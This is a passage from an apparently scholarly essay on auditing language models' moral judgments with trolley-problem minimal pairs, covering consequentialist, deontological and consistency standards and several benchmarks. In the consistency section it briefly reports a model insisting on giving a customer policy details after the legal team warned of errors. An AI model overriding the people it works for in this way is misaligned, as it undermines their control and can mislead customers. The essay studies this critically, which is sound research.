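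### Fixing the outcomes

To apply the criterion, the auditor has to write the outcomes into both versions of a pair: who dies, who survives, with what probability, and whether anything else follows, such as a prosecution or a copycat. Stating the outcomes affects models' decisions. *Moral Safety in LLMs (2026)* compared decisions on the same dilemmas with and without the consequences stated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same decision on 84.0% of 100 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 87.8% of 98. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the changes, but an auditor who leaves the consequences unstated risks mistaking a model's guess about them for a response to force.

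The model also has to accept what the auditor stipulates. The simplest check is to ask it, in a separate run, how likely the five are to survive in each version. Greene and colleagues asked their human participants a similar question and found that doubts about the outcome explained only a small part of the difference in judgments between the switch and footbridge cases. But the estimate a model gives may not be the one that drives its verdict, so a better check is to vary the probability stated in the dilemma and find where the verdict changes.

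Call that tipping point p*. A model that counts only lives should approve of the act above 20% and reject it below, whether the agent uses a pole or a trapdoor. If the model opens the trapdoor at 20% but will not use the pole until success is 90% likely, the extra benefit it demands before using force is

5p* − 1 = 5(0.9) − 1 = 3.5 expected lives.

The consequentialist standard allows no such added weight. A model that ignores the stated probabilities and gives the same verdict at 5% as at 95% either does not treat those probabilities as true or does not judge by outcomes.

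### Passing by not responding

A model that responds to none of the four features passes every minimal pair under this standard, because E and A are both zero. If it approves of turning the trolley, it also approves of shoving the man with bare hands, using his body as the means, after reading a graphic account of his death. Most people would find that alarming, but a consequentialist would say that their alarm also needs a justification, and that the model is right to treat the two cases alike because the same number of people die in each.

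Few models are likely to be so indifferent. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o always gave the utilitarian answer to a trolley dilemma when the prompt described the scenario, but answered "No" to the footbridge push in at least 97% of runs. The consequentialist standard allows no drop, and the human drops were only 30 to 42 points, so a model that drops by at least 97 points would fail by either standard. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave the utilitarian answer to the described footbridge case in 43% to 71% of runs. An auditor who calls this an improvement because it seems to reflect Greene's conscious reasoning again needs the moral premise. Reversing the order of the options also raised the share of "No" answers from the reasoning models, which is an error by any standard.

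In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments? (2026)*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected pushing the stranger because it uses the stranger as a mere means. Many philosophers would endorse that reason, but a consequentialist auditor would still mark the refusal wrong. Qwen3.5-397B approved of pulling the lever on the principle that the best action does the least harm and saves the most lives. That principle makes no exception for pushing, so the auditor should test the model on the push before giving it credit for the principle.

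Minimal pairs on the four features alone cannot identify a consequentialist, because a model that refuses to intervene in every dilemma also has an E of zero. The larger models in *MoCa* leaned towards this passivity. The auditor therefore also needs pairs in which only the outcome changes. Intervening might save five people in one version and none in the other, or one version might have the agent turn the trolley away from one person and onto five. For these pairs A is large, and a model that doesn't respond to the change fails.

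## Deontological theory as the standard

Suppose a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. He refuses to donate his organs, but the surgeon could cut him up anyway and save all five. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reports that everybody she asked said the surgeon may not do this, but that a driver may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one.

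In both cases, one person dies and five live. If the other outcomes are equal too, a model that approves of the driver and condemns the surgeon fails the consequentialist standard. An auditor who treats any sensitivity to how a harm comes about as an error has therefore assumed consequentialism before running any tests.

Deontologists hold that people have claims that limit what others may do to them, even for a greater good. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, discusses such limits as side constraints. A side constraint takes priority over the good of saving lives, so an agent may save lives only in ways that respect it. Thomson makes a similar point with Ronald Dworkin's phrase that rights "trump" utilities. The five patients badly need help, but they have no claim to another man's kidneys, and adding a sixth patient in the same condition would not give them a claim.

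### Double effect and using people

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to say which ways of causing harm are ruled out. Two traditional Catholic formulations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* amount to four conditions for an act that has a good effect and a bad one:

1. The act itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
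3. The bad effect does not produce the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify accepting the bad one.

In the switch case, turning the trolley is in itself an indifferent act, and the agent intends only to save the five. They survive because the trolley leaves their track, whether or not it then hits anyone. Saving five lives is a serious reason to accept one death, so the act meets all four conditions. In the footbridge case the third condition fails, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the man. It fails for the same reason if he falls through a trapdoor.

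Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, illustrates the difference in intention. If the man on the side track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not jump off and kill him with a crowbar. But if the man on the footbridge caught hold of the railing, the agent would have to prise his fingers loose for the plan to work.

Even defenders of the doctrine disagree about the switch. Its traditional Catholic form absolutely prohibits causing an innocent person's death as a means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites Elizabeth Anscombe as an absolutist who denied that the doctrine permits turning the trolley. An act that meets the third condition may still be wrong for another reason.

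Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity leads to a similar result by different reasoning. As Thomson quotes it, we must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only". Because of the word "only", a passenger may use a taxi driver as a means, since the driver has agreed to the trip. The formula also covers cases without injury, because someone who borrows money on a false promise treats the lender as a means only, even if the lender never misses the money.

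Thomson suggests testing whether a rescue uses someone by asking if the plan would still work had that person vanished just before the agent began. The surgeon would have no organs without the young man, and nothing would stop the trolley without the man on the footbridge. But if the man on the side track vanished, the agent could still turn the trolley and save the five. Thomson herself thinks the test is too simple, partly because a looped track can make the victim necessary to the rescue, and she doesn't think that makes it wrong to turn the trolley.

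Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, combines the two ideas by defending a revised doctrine of double effect on "vaguely Kantian" grounds. In what he calls direct agency, the agent harms someone by deliberately involving them in a plan because their involvement serves it. Quinn thinks this is harder to justify than other harm because it adds a "morally offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes".

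Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect can count against an agent even when the harm itself isn't useful. The agent on the footbridge needs the man's weight and would be glad if he stopped the trolley and walked away, but the plan still treats him as available for use. In the side-track case, the man has no role in the agent's plan. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, criticises Quinn's reformulation, so the wording of even this revised doctrine is not settled.

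Quinn's doctrine is not absolute. It requires a larger benefit to justify direct agency than to justify the same harm as a side effect. An auditor can test for this by varying the number of people saved. Let nₛ be the smallest number for which a model accepts one death as a side effect, and nₘ the smallest number for which it accepts one death as a means. Quinn's doctrine requires

nₘ > nₛ,

but gives no figure for the gap. On an absolutist version, no number is large enough for nₘ. On either version, nₘ should be the same for bare hands, a pole and a trapdoor, because the agent needs the man's body equally in all three.

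Which models pass depends on the version of deontology the auditor chooses. GPT-4o, which approved of the switch and almost always refused the push, failed both the consequentialist and the human standard. A deontologist who absolutely forbids using people as a means, but permits turning the trolley, would expect almost exactly those answers. The auditor would still need to replace the push with a trapdoor to find out whether GPT-4o was responding to the use of the man or to the shove.

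### Rival explanations of the same cases

Foot devised the tram case while examining the doctrine of double effect. She compares the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most of us would let the driver steer towards one person instead of five, but would be appalled if the judge framed the man. Foot once found such arguments for double effect conclusive, but came to think that another distinction better explains our different reactions.

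Negative duties are duties not to injure people, and positive duties are duties to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury. The judge would injure one man to help five others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

To separate her explanation from double effect, Foot describes a hospital that can save five patients by making a certain gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect of no use to anyone, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot concludes that the distinction between intending and foreseeing plays "only a quite subsidiary role" in such cases.

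If she is right, the auditor has to specify whether the person deciding is the trolley's driver or a passer-by, because a driver who does nothing kills five people, while a passer-by who does nothing only fails to save them. Many versions of the dilemma make the reader a passer-by beside the track, and Foot's argument about the driver doesn't show that a passer-by may turn the trolley.

Thomson argued in 1985 that the passer-by may do so. The passer-by redirects an existing threat from five people to one, using means that do not themselves infringe any stringent right of that person. The surgeon does neither, since organ failure threatens his patients and he cannot transfer it to the young man. Making the gas also creates a new danger. If fumes were already drifting towards five patients, Thomson thinks we could deflect them towards one.

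The man on the footbridge does come under the threat that faced the five, so his case requires the second part of the explanation. Toppling him infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm, whereas turning the trolley would not in itself wrong the man on the side track if it somehow missed him. Thomson adds that the stringency of a right matters. She accepts that an agent may borrow the victim's nail file without permission to work the switch, but not that he may topple someone onto the track.

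In her 2008 article "Turning the Trolley", Thomson withdrew her earlier view that the passer-by may turn the trolley. In her argument, as Kamm sets it out, the passer-by could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality doesn't require him to die for the five. But if he wouldn't do so, Thomson argues, he can't decently make someone else die for them, and the man on the side track hasn't agreed to. The driver's position is different, because he will kill five people if he doesn't turn the trolley.

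*Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that this later position is mistaken, and Kamm also rejects it. She imagines putting a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else. She thinks I may do this even if I would refuse to put up a shield that sent the trolley towards me. So a person can be free to refuse a sacrifice and still be permitted to impose a loss on someone else. The example is persuasive, though someone who shares Thomson's later doubts about the switch may also doubt the shield.

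On Thomson's later position, the passer-by may neither turn the trolley nor push the man, so A is zero between the two cases, as it is for a consequentialist. But the consequentialist expects approval of both acts and Thomson expects disapproval of both, so an auditor can tell the two standards apart only by looking at the verdicts themselves.

Kamm's own account concerns the causal relations between the harm and the greater good. The trolley's turning away from the five constitutes their freedom from its threat, rather than causing that freedom as a later effect. The harm to the man on the side track therefore comes from something that is already part of the good.

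Kamm thinks it is impermissible to set off a bomb that knocks the trolley off its course if a flying fragment kills a bystander. The death is a side effect, but the explosion kills directly and is only a cause of the rescue. Toppling the man from the bridge is also impermissible, because the harm to him is itself a mere means to the good. If the five are sitting on a turntable, however, Kamm thinks the agent may swing them out of the trolley's path even if their arrival in the safe area sets off a rockfall that kills someone, because that death results from their being safe.

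Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm generalises from these cases. An agent may act if the greater good, or part of it, leads to the lesser harm. An agent may not act if a mere means to the good directly causes the harm, or if the harm is itself a mere means. She suggests that the permissible cases substitute one person for others as the victim, while the impermissible ones subordinate that person to the others.

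Kamm also gives a counterexample to her own principle. The trolley and a tractor are both about to kill the five, and turning the trolley happens to make it press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley seems permissible, but it does not by itself make the five safe. Kamm calls her formulation rough and expects it to need changes, so an auditor who adopts it should state which version the audit uses.

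### Theories and features

The table shows how these positions apply to the four features. "No mention" means that the text doesn't discuss the feature and that nothing it treats as decisive depends on that feature.

| Position | Personal force | Physical contact | Means and side effect | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Irrelevant: no mention in the four conditions | Irrelevant: no mention in the four conditions | Relevant: the bad effect must not produce the good one | Irrelevant: no mention |
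| Kant's formula, as Thomson quotes it | Irrelevant: no mention | Irrelevant: no mention | Relevant: "never as a means only" | Irrelevant: no mention |
| Quinn's revised doctrine | Irrelevant: no mention | Irrelevant: no mention | Relevant: the agent presumes that the victim is "available" | Irrelevant: no mention |
| Foot's negative and positive duties | Irrelevant: releasing fumes is already an injury | Irrelevant: releasing fumes is already an injury | Relevant, but in a "quite subsidiary role" | Irrelevant: no mention |
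| Thomson's 1985 account of rights | Indirectly relevant: a shove infringes a right, and so does toppling the man without one | Indirectly relevant, for the same reason | Indirectly relevant: rights probably explain why using people is wrong | Irrelevant: no mention |
| Thomson's 2008 position, as Kamm reports it | Irrelevant: a more "drastic" assault misleads people | Irrelevant, for the same reason | Irrelevant for a passer-by, who may neither turn the trolley nor push | Irrelevant: no mention |
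| Kamm's principle | Irrelevant: a device that topples the man is as wrong as a push | Irrelevant, for the same reason | Relevant, as part of the wider causal structure | Irrelevant: no mention |

None of these seven positions gives independent weight to personal force or contact. The most direct evidence is a case in which Kamm has a mechanical device topple the man, because some people think that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong and she disagrees. Thomson came to think that people wrongly permit the passer-by to turn the trolley because doing so looks like a less drastic assault than a push.

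Kamm doubts Thomson's account of why people judge as they do. She imagines an agent who stops the first trolley by turning a second one into it, and the second trolley kills a bystander on the way. The agent would again be merely turning a trolley, but Kamm doubts that people would approve. She still agrees with Thomson that force has no moral weight of its own.

Several of the other entries rely on a text not mentioning a feature, which is weaker evidence, and all seven positions come from or through one philosophical debate. The table supports the claim that hardly any deontological theory treats force or contact as morally relevant in itself, but it can't show that none could, because another deontologist could add a principle about touch.

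Vividness has the least support of the four. If an auditor describes the scream and the broken bones without changing the facts, the agent's plan and the victim's rights stay the same. A description that implies a slower or more painful death changes the facts and could affect the fourth condition of double effect.

### The best case for physical contact

People have an authority over their own bodies that they don't have over the world around them. A stranger who grabs your arm wrongs you even if the grip leaves no mark, but if you consent, the same grip can be help across a road. A deontologist could therefore say that an agent who pushes the man by hand wrongs him twice, by touching him without consent and by killing him, while an agent who drops him through a trapdoor wrongs him only by killing him.

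However, bodily integrity protects the man from more than being pushed by hand. Pushing him with a pole intrudes on his body just as much, and dropping him through a trapdoor takes control of his body without touching it. Thomson considers a man leaning on a low handrail, whom the agent can send over the edge by wobbling the rail. She thinks this is no more permissible than shoving him. Wobbling a rail does not in itself wrong anyone, but here it saves the five only by toppling the man, and he has a right not to be toppled.

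Bodily integrity and consent apply to the man dropped through the trapdoor just as much as to the man who is pushed. Even if the trolley stopped short of him, he could still complain that someone had dropped him off a bridge without his consent.

In common-law countries, battery is roughly intentional, harmful or offensive contact with another person's body without that person's consent. It doesn't require injury, so the law recognises unwanted touching as a wrong in itself, but the contact need not be with the wrongdoer's body. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down, and she hit the ground. The Supreme Court of Washington held that this was battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, and it is hard to distinguish moving the chair from removing the floor from under a man.

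The same reasoning seems to apply to the switch case, where the agent knows that the trolley will strike the man on the side track. A court might accept a defence of necessity, but the definition of battery alone would not distinguish turning the trolley from pushing.

Older English law offers somewhat better support because it distinguished direct from indirect injuries. If a man threw a log into the road, the injury was direct if the log hit someone and indirect if someone later tripped over it. On that basis, a shove with a pole might be direct and a fall through a trapdoor indirect. But the distinction decided which kind of legal action the victim had to bring, not how wrong the injury was. It also gave no special weight to contact, since the man who threw the log touched nobody.

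Even if an auditor accepts that unwanted touching is a small additional wrong, Thomson's point about stringent and trivial rights limits its weight. If a hand on the back is a minor offence beside the killing, A between the hand and pole cases should be close to zero. A model that permits the killing with a pole but forbids it by hand gives the touch far more weight than this argument supports.

Physical contact can matter much more in a dilemma about something other than killing. If a doctor wants to learn about a patient who has refused an examination, examining the patient anyway is very different from reading the notes of an earlier visit. Here A may be large, because the patient's consent to being touched is at stake. An auditor should therefore call contact spurious in a particular pair, not in moral judgment generally.

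### Naming the principle

Deontology doesn't provide a single reference standard, because its principles give different answers to the same pairs of cases. A model's answers might permit a passer-by to turn the trolley or use the bomb whose fragment kills a bystander, but forbid him to push the man or drop him through a trapdoor. These answers fit double effect on the usual reading, since both permitted deaths are side effects. But under Kamm's principle the answer about the bomb is wrong, and under Thomson's later position the answers about the bomb and the switch are both wrong.

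The auditor therefore has to name the principle and its version, and work out A from it for each pair. Others can check and dispute a finding such as "The model fails Quinn's doctrine because it requires no more lives saved to justify harm as a means than harm as a side effect." The finding "The model fails to reason deontologically" could describe a model that agrees with Foot. However, if a model forbids the push but permits the trapdoor, none of the seven positions supports the difference, and the auditor can report that without choosing one.

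## Consistency and published principles as the standard

An auditor who doesn't want to choose between moral theories can use the more modest standard of consistency. By this standard, a model's answers should stay the same when nothing morally relevant changes. They should also fit the principles stated in the model's own output, or the document in which its developer describes how it should behave.

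Most researchers have instead compared models' judgments with a reference, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that 52 made this kind of comparison. Only 28 assessed consistency, and 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, meaning within acceptable bounds even if they didn't match a particular answer.

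Snoswell and his co-authors want to reverse these priorities. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so there is usually no agreed truth to score against. Combining people's answers doesn't solve this, because the combined view can contradict itself. Suppose three people consider the footbridge case. Ann thinks using a person as a means is always wrong and that pushing the man uses him this way. Ben accepts the principle but denies that the push uses the man. Cal thinks the push uses him but rejects the principle. Two of the three accept the principle and two think it applies, yet Ben and Cal outvote Ann and permit the push.

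The survey's alternative is to expect from models what people in a pluralistic society expect from one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Others can then predict its actions and cooperate with it, even if they disagree with its views.

### Invariance in 1,000 generated cases

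*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* turns part of this proposal into a benchmark called MORPH-1K, released in July 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model finds the same morally relevant features in a story after the researchers add irrelevant material.

Claude Opus 4.6 drew up 52 themes for the stories from a dictionary of 3,270 words, with crowd-sourced scores for how strongly each word suggests moral concerns such as care or loyalty. GPT-5.4 then wrote 4,532 short stories on these themes, and the researchers selected 1,000. In one, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her elderly relatives, while her father wants to keep the family's tradition of dividing up the work every New Year.

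The researchers made three kinds of addition. The first was an unrelated narrative before the story. This narrative was unpleasant, neutral or pleasant, and came from an earlier study of moral distractors. The second was extra detail in the story, such as a clock ticking while Anika's family talks, or the fact that Anika "works as a nurse". The third was an old chat before the story, such as a request for help with illustrating a scene from the Bible.

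Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each version, three times per version. To compare the lists, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts text into vectors that point in similar directions when the meanings are similar. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. For lists X and Y, the similarity score is

sim(X → Y) = the average, over the features x in X, of the highest cos(x, y) for any feature y in Y.

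The researchers calculated it in both directions because the lists could differ in length. To learn what a low score looks like, they also compared each model's answers to 500 pairs of unrelated stories. Each model's floor was between 0.57 and 0.69.

The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition, but the content of the features was much more stable. The models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, and each stayed at least about 0.16 above its floor in every condition. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a far smaller model included as a check, scored at or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect a failure.

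The researchers conclude that the additions mostly affected how finely the models divided their answers, not what they treated as relevant. They concede that the changes in number could also reflect moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect.

### What a stable list can hide

The researchers also warn that invariance tests are better at detecting failure than at showing that a model judges well. A model that gave the same generic list for every story would be perfectly stable while ignoring the story's details. The floors offer some protection, because such a model's answers to unrelated stories would be just as similar and it would never score above its own floor, but a model whose answers were only partly generic could still pass. The researchers therefore recommend occasional checks on the quality of the original answers. They rely on earlier comparisons with human judgment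 to argue that models handle the unaltered stories well, so the method still depends on the human standard, which it extends to noisy cases.

The floors are also low. A model exceeds its floor if its two answers about Anika are more alike than its answers about Anika and someone in a different story. A stricter test would compare two sets of answers to the same unaltered story, which would show how much the lists vary without any additions.

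Averaging can also hide the kind of error that an audit of a single feature looks for. Suppose a model lists ten features of the altered story. Nine match the original list at 0.86, but the tenth, that Anika is a nurse, matches nothing better than 0.61. The average is then

(9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10 = 0.835.

That is only 0.025 lower than before, and the scores already vary between stories with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05. The model might also list the same features both times but reach different verdicts. MORPH-1K would not detect this because it doesn't measure verdicts.

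### Who decides what is irrelevant

MORPH-1K assumes that the allowed effect, A, is zero for every addition. The researchers made that decision when they told GPT-5.4 to insert details they had already classed as non-moral, and then a feature that might matter in another story but supposedly not in this one.

To check the results, they accepted an altered story only if its ratio of moral to non-moral words, as scored by the dictionary, was lower than the original's. Two experts also read a sample of the altered stories and, after reading 30, agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

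The word scores are weak evidence of irrelevance. Adding enough neutral words lowers the ratio whatever those words describe. Anika is a nurse, for example, so she may know better than her father what care the relatives need, and her family may expect more of her. A reader could reasonably count either fact as relevant. The experts could consider such things, but they saw few of the stories. Even if they had found no relevant additions in 30 randomly chosen stories, the rate in the full set could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level.

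This is a minor problem for most of the additions. No familiar moral theory makes Anika's duties to her relatives depend on an earlier chat about Bible illustrations. The weather is irrelevant to most dilemmas for the same reason, although rain could matter if it made the bridge slippery. When theories that disagree about most other things all set A at zero, an auditor can use invariance without choosing between them.

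Moral theories disagree about whether it matters that a death is a means or a side effect. In one version of the loop case, a man's body stops the trolley, and in the other a heavy weight behind him does. The word scores would hardly change, because both versions describe the same death in nearly the same words. If experts were asked whether the change matters, the answer would depend on which experts were chosen. A consequentialist would call the change irrelevant, while a defender of double effect would say that it decides the case. If a model listed "uses the man's body" as a relevant feature of only one version, the consequentialist would see instability and the defender of double effect would see moral sensitivity.

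### Consistent verdicts

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tests verdicts for more than invariance. It gave nine models decisions to make in three simulated jobs, with five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes. A model's verdicts should be stable across paraphrases, and if they change as the stakes rise, they should move in only one direction. The model should also be decisive and choose an option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits.

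Rewording alone changed the rate at which a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. An auditor can report that as a failure without choosing a moral theory. The last condition also covers some cases in which a model fails to respond to relevant facts. In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisted on giving a customer the details even after the legal team had warned of errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

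An auditor who wants to know which of two models was right needs a standard other than consistency. In the ambiguous version of the same scenario, where both options were defensible, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the information, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction to withhold it 85% to 90% of the time. Their overall scores for the scenario were still nearly identical, at 0.81 and 0.80. The researchers intended this, because they propose consistency as a minimum requirement for any aligned system, whatever its values.

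Even this floor is not completely neutral. If a model takes an action in a share p of runs, its decisiveness at one level of stakes is

D = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

D is 1 if the model always makes the same choice and 0 if it splits evenly. In the 42-country survey of trolley judgments, average approval of the footbridge push was 51%. A model that approved in 51% of runs would match that average and have a D of 0.0004. The view that an agent shouldn't decide at random just because people are divided is sensible, but it concerns how to act under moral disagreement and conflicts with using the spread of human answers as the standard.

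People with different moral views can more easily agree that a model's judgments should move in only one direction as the number of people saved rises. A utilitarian starts pushing at two, a follower of Quinn's doctrine may start at some higher number, and an absolutist never pushes, so all three meet the requirement. A model that pushes to save five, refuses to save ten and pushes again to save twenty fails under all three views. But the auditor can't place harm as a means and harm as a side effect on such a scale without first deciding which is worse, or whether either is.

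### The model's own principles

The auditor can ask the model for a principle instead of choosing one. Before showing the model any minimal pairs, the auditor asks it in separate runs which features should change its judgment and in which direction, then works out A from the reply. Models with different principles then get different tests.

| Principle the model states | Harm as a means instead of a side effect | Shove with a pole instead of a trapdoor |
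|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Approval should fall | No change |
| Only outcomes matter | No change | No change |
| Muscular force makes a killing worse | No change | Approval should fall |

Suppose two models approve of turning the trolley onto the loop when the weight will stop it, but not when the man's body will. The model that endorses double effect passes, and the model that rejects it in favour of outcomes fails, even though their answers are identical. People also criticise one another for breaking principles that they don't themselves share. The failure shows that the model's principle and its verdicts conflict, but not which of them is mistaken. A model whose stated principle is that only outcomes matter, but which refuses to push, may have a bad principle and a sound verdict.

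Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justifications really grounded those verdicts. They argue that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same consideration as equally binding in similar situations, which a minimal pair can check.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If its stated view is that killing by hand is much worse than the same killing with a pole, and its answers match that view, it passes this test, even though none of the deontological positions considered earlier gives touch that much weight. A model that assigned no value to strangers' lives would also pass if it sacrificed strangers reliably.

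A model can also pass the test by being vague, since no verdict can contradict "it depends on the circumstances." The auditor can reduce this problem by making the model predict whether each feature should raise, lower or not change its approval, and by reporting refusals to predict separately. Asking for the principle in several wordings also helps. If paraphrasing can reverse a model's verdicts, it may also change the principles the model states, which would leave no settled principle to check the verdicts against.

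### The developer's document

Developers publish accounts of how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduced a document that the company uses in training and says directly shapes Claude's behaviour. An audit against such a document therefore tests whether the developer built the model it intended, which matters to anyone who relies on the developer's promises.

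The current version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) gives only partial guidance on the disputed features. It lists considerations that affect how much weight a potential harm should have, including its probability and severity, the number of people affected, whether Claude is the proximate cause, and consent. The list doesn't mention whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The seven hard constraints, which are acts that Claude must never perform, also don't include using people as means.

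The hard constraints have a deontological form. They restrict what Claude itself does and don't require it to minimise the same acts by others. For example, Claude may not undermine legitimate human oversight even to prevent someone else's biological weapons attack. Askell and Carlsmith defend this form as predictable and reliable, which a consequentialist could also accept as reasons for a firm rule. An auditor therefore can't infer from these constraints that Claude should judge the case of the man on the bridge as a deontologist would.

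The constitution is more explicit about direct harm, but its distinction is not about personal force. Askell and Carlsmith write that direct harms are generally worse than harms that Claude facilitates and a third party freely carries out. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. In the footbridge case, no third party acts between the agent and the death, whether the agent uses a pole or a trapdoor. Both are therefore direct harms, and the passage gives no reason to judge them differently. The distinction would matter if Claude explained the trapdoor to someone else, who then decided to open it.

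The constitution's guidance on emotion mostly concerns what Claude writes. Claude may appeal to people's emotions only in ways that are "accurate and relevant", which doesn't determine how Claude should respond when a user describes a death in graphic detail. Askell and Carlsmith do want the hard constraints to withstand emotional appeals, so A is zero for the acts they forbid, no matter how moving the plea is. But most moral dilemmas involve no hard constraint.

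Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to adopt a fixed ethical framework. They ask it to take moral intuitions seriously "even when they resist systematic justification" and to keep its confidence in competing ethical positions in line with the evidence. This passage could support either a model that became somewhat less willing to act when harm was a means or one that didn't.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A death that a plan requires as a means and one that it causes as a side effect are both foreseeable, so this value alone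 doesn't distinguish between them.

Care, another of the five values, includes following relevant social norms. Even if this covers the common aversion to pushing people off bridges, as an auditor might argue, a norm against pushing people doesn't establish that pushing someone is worse than dropping them through a trapdoor. To derive A, the auditor would need a much more specific clause, or an example that settles a hard case. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants when a case is difficult.

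OpenAI has audited its models against an earlier version of the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 of its clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7 using the Spec and a short rubric, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking itself. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise.

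Each conversation starts from a clause in the Spec, so the method can't test a feature that no clause addresses. An auditor also can't tell from a compliant response what caused it. The auditor could turn the conversations into minimal pairs, for example by keeping the clause and the request the same and making the user's description of a harm more graphic.

### What silence allows an auditor to infer

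If Anthropic's constitution doesn't mention a feature, A is undetermined, and it would be a mistake to set it at zero. Askell and Carlsmith present their considerations as examples, not as a complete list, and they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, so they may still want Claude to weigh a feature they leave out. But the omission doesn't mean that Claude may give the feature any amount of weight. The auditor can therefore report how far the model's judgment moved but can't call the movement a violation of the constitution.

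Where a clause does apply, a mismatch is a failure by the developer's own standard, even if the developer expects it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging such mismatches: its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A match shows that the developer kept its word, but if the clause were mistaken, a model that shared the mistake would still pass.

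The auditor can also send the developer the minimal pair and ask what it intended. If the developer publishes an answer, later audits can use it to set A. If the developer declines, the auditor can report that it has made no public commitment on whether the model should treat a man's death differently when the plan depends on it.

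## Personal force and physical contact

Pushing a man off a bridge with bare hands involves both personal force and physical contact. A person or model that condemns the push could be responding to either feature. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman et al., 2009) introduced the concept of personal force partly to separate the two.

Shooting someone doesn't count as personal force, because an explosion drives the bullet. Neither does releasing a weight above someone's head, because gravity brings it down. Greene and colleagues leave open whether throwing and pulling count in the same way as pushing.

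### The pole, the trapdoor and the speedboat

For experiment 1a, Greene and colleagues recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one of four versions of the footbridge case. A bystander named Joe can stop the trolley by sending a workman with a heavy backpack onto the tracks. Joe is too light to stop the trolley himself and has no time to remove the backpack.

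| How Joe sends the workman onto the tracks | Personal force | Physical contact | Joe stands near him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | No | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a remote switch | No | No | No |

Each version differs from the next in one feature. Participants rated the action's moral acceptability on a nine-point scale. Their average rating was 0.40 standard deviations lower with the pole than with the nearby switch (d = 0.40, p = .006). Ratings did not differ significantly between pushing by hand and pushing with the pole (p = .23), or between the nearby and remote switches (p = .74).

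Experiment 1b repeated the test with a different story. A speedboat can save five drowning swimmers only if the agent lightens it by getting rid of a passenger who cannot swim. Ninety-one online volunteers each rated one version on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. The average rating was 2.28 when the agent pushed the passenger by hand, 2.33 when he used an oar, and 3.3 when he accelerated so that the passenger fell off the back. Force again had a significant effect (d = 0.69, p = .02) and contact did not (p = .89). All three averages were below "permissible", so people on average disapproved of the act even without force, and force lowered their ratings further.

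These experiments are stronger evidence that force matters to people than that contact doesn't. The test statistic in experiment 1a implies a difference between hands and pole of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.28. Contact could therefore have had an effect as large as the one measured for force. In experiment 1b, with about 30 people per version, the difference of 0.05 points has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points.

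Neither experiment included contact without force, such as Joe resting a hand on the workman's shoulder while opening the trapdoor. Touch might affect people's judgments in that version even if it makes no difference when Joe shoves the workman.

### Force and intended harm

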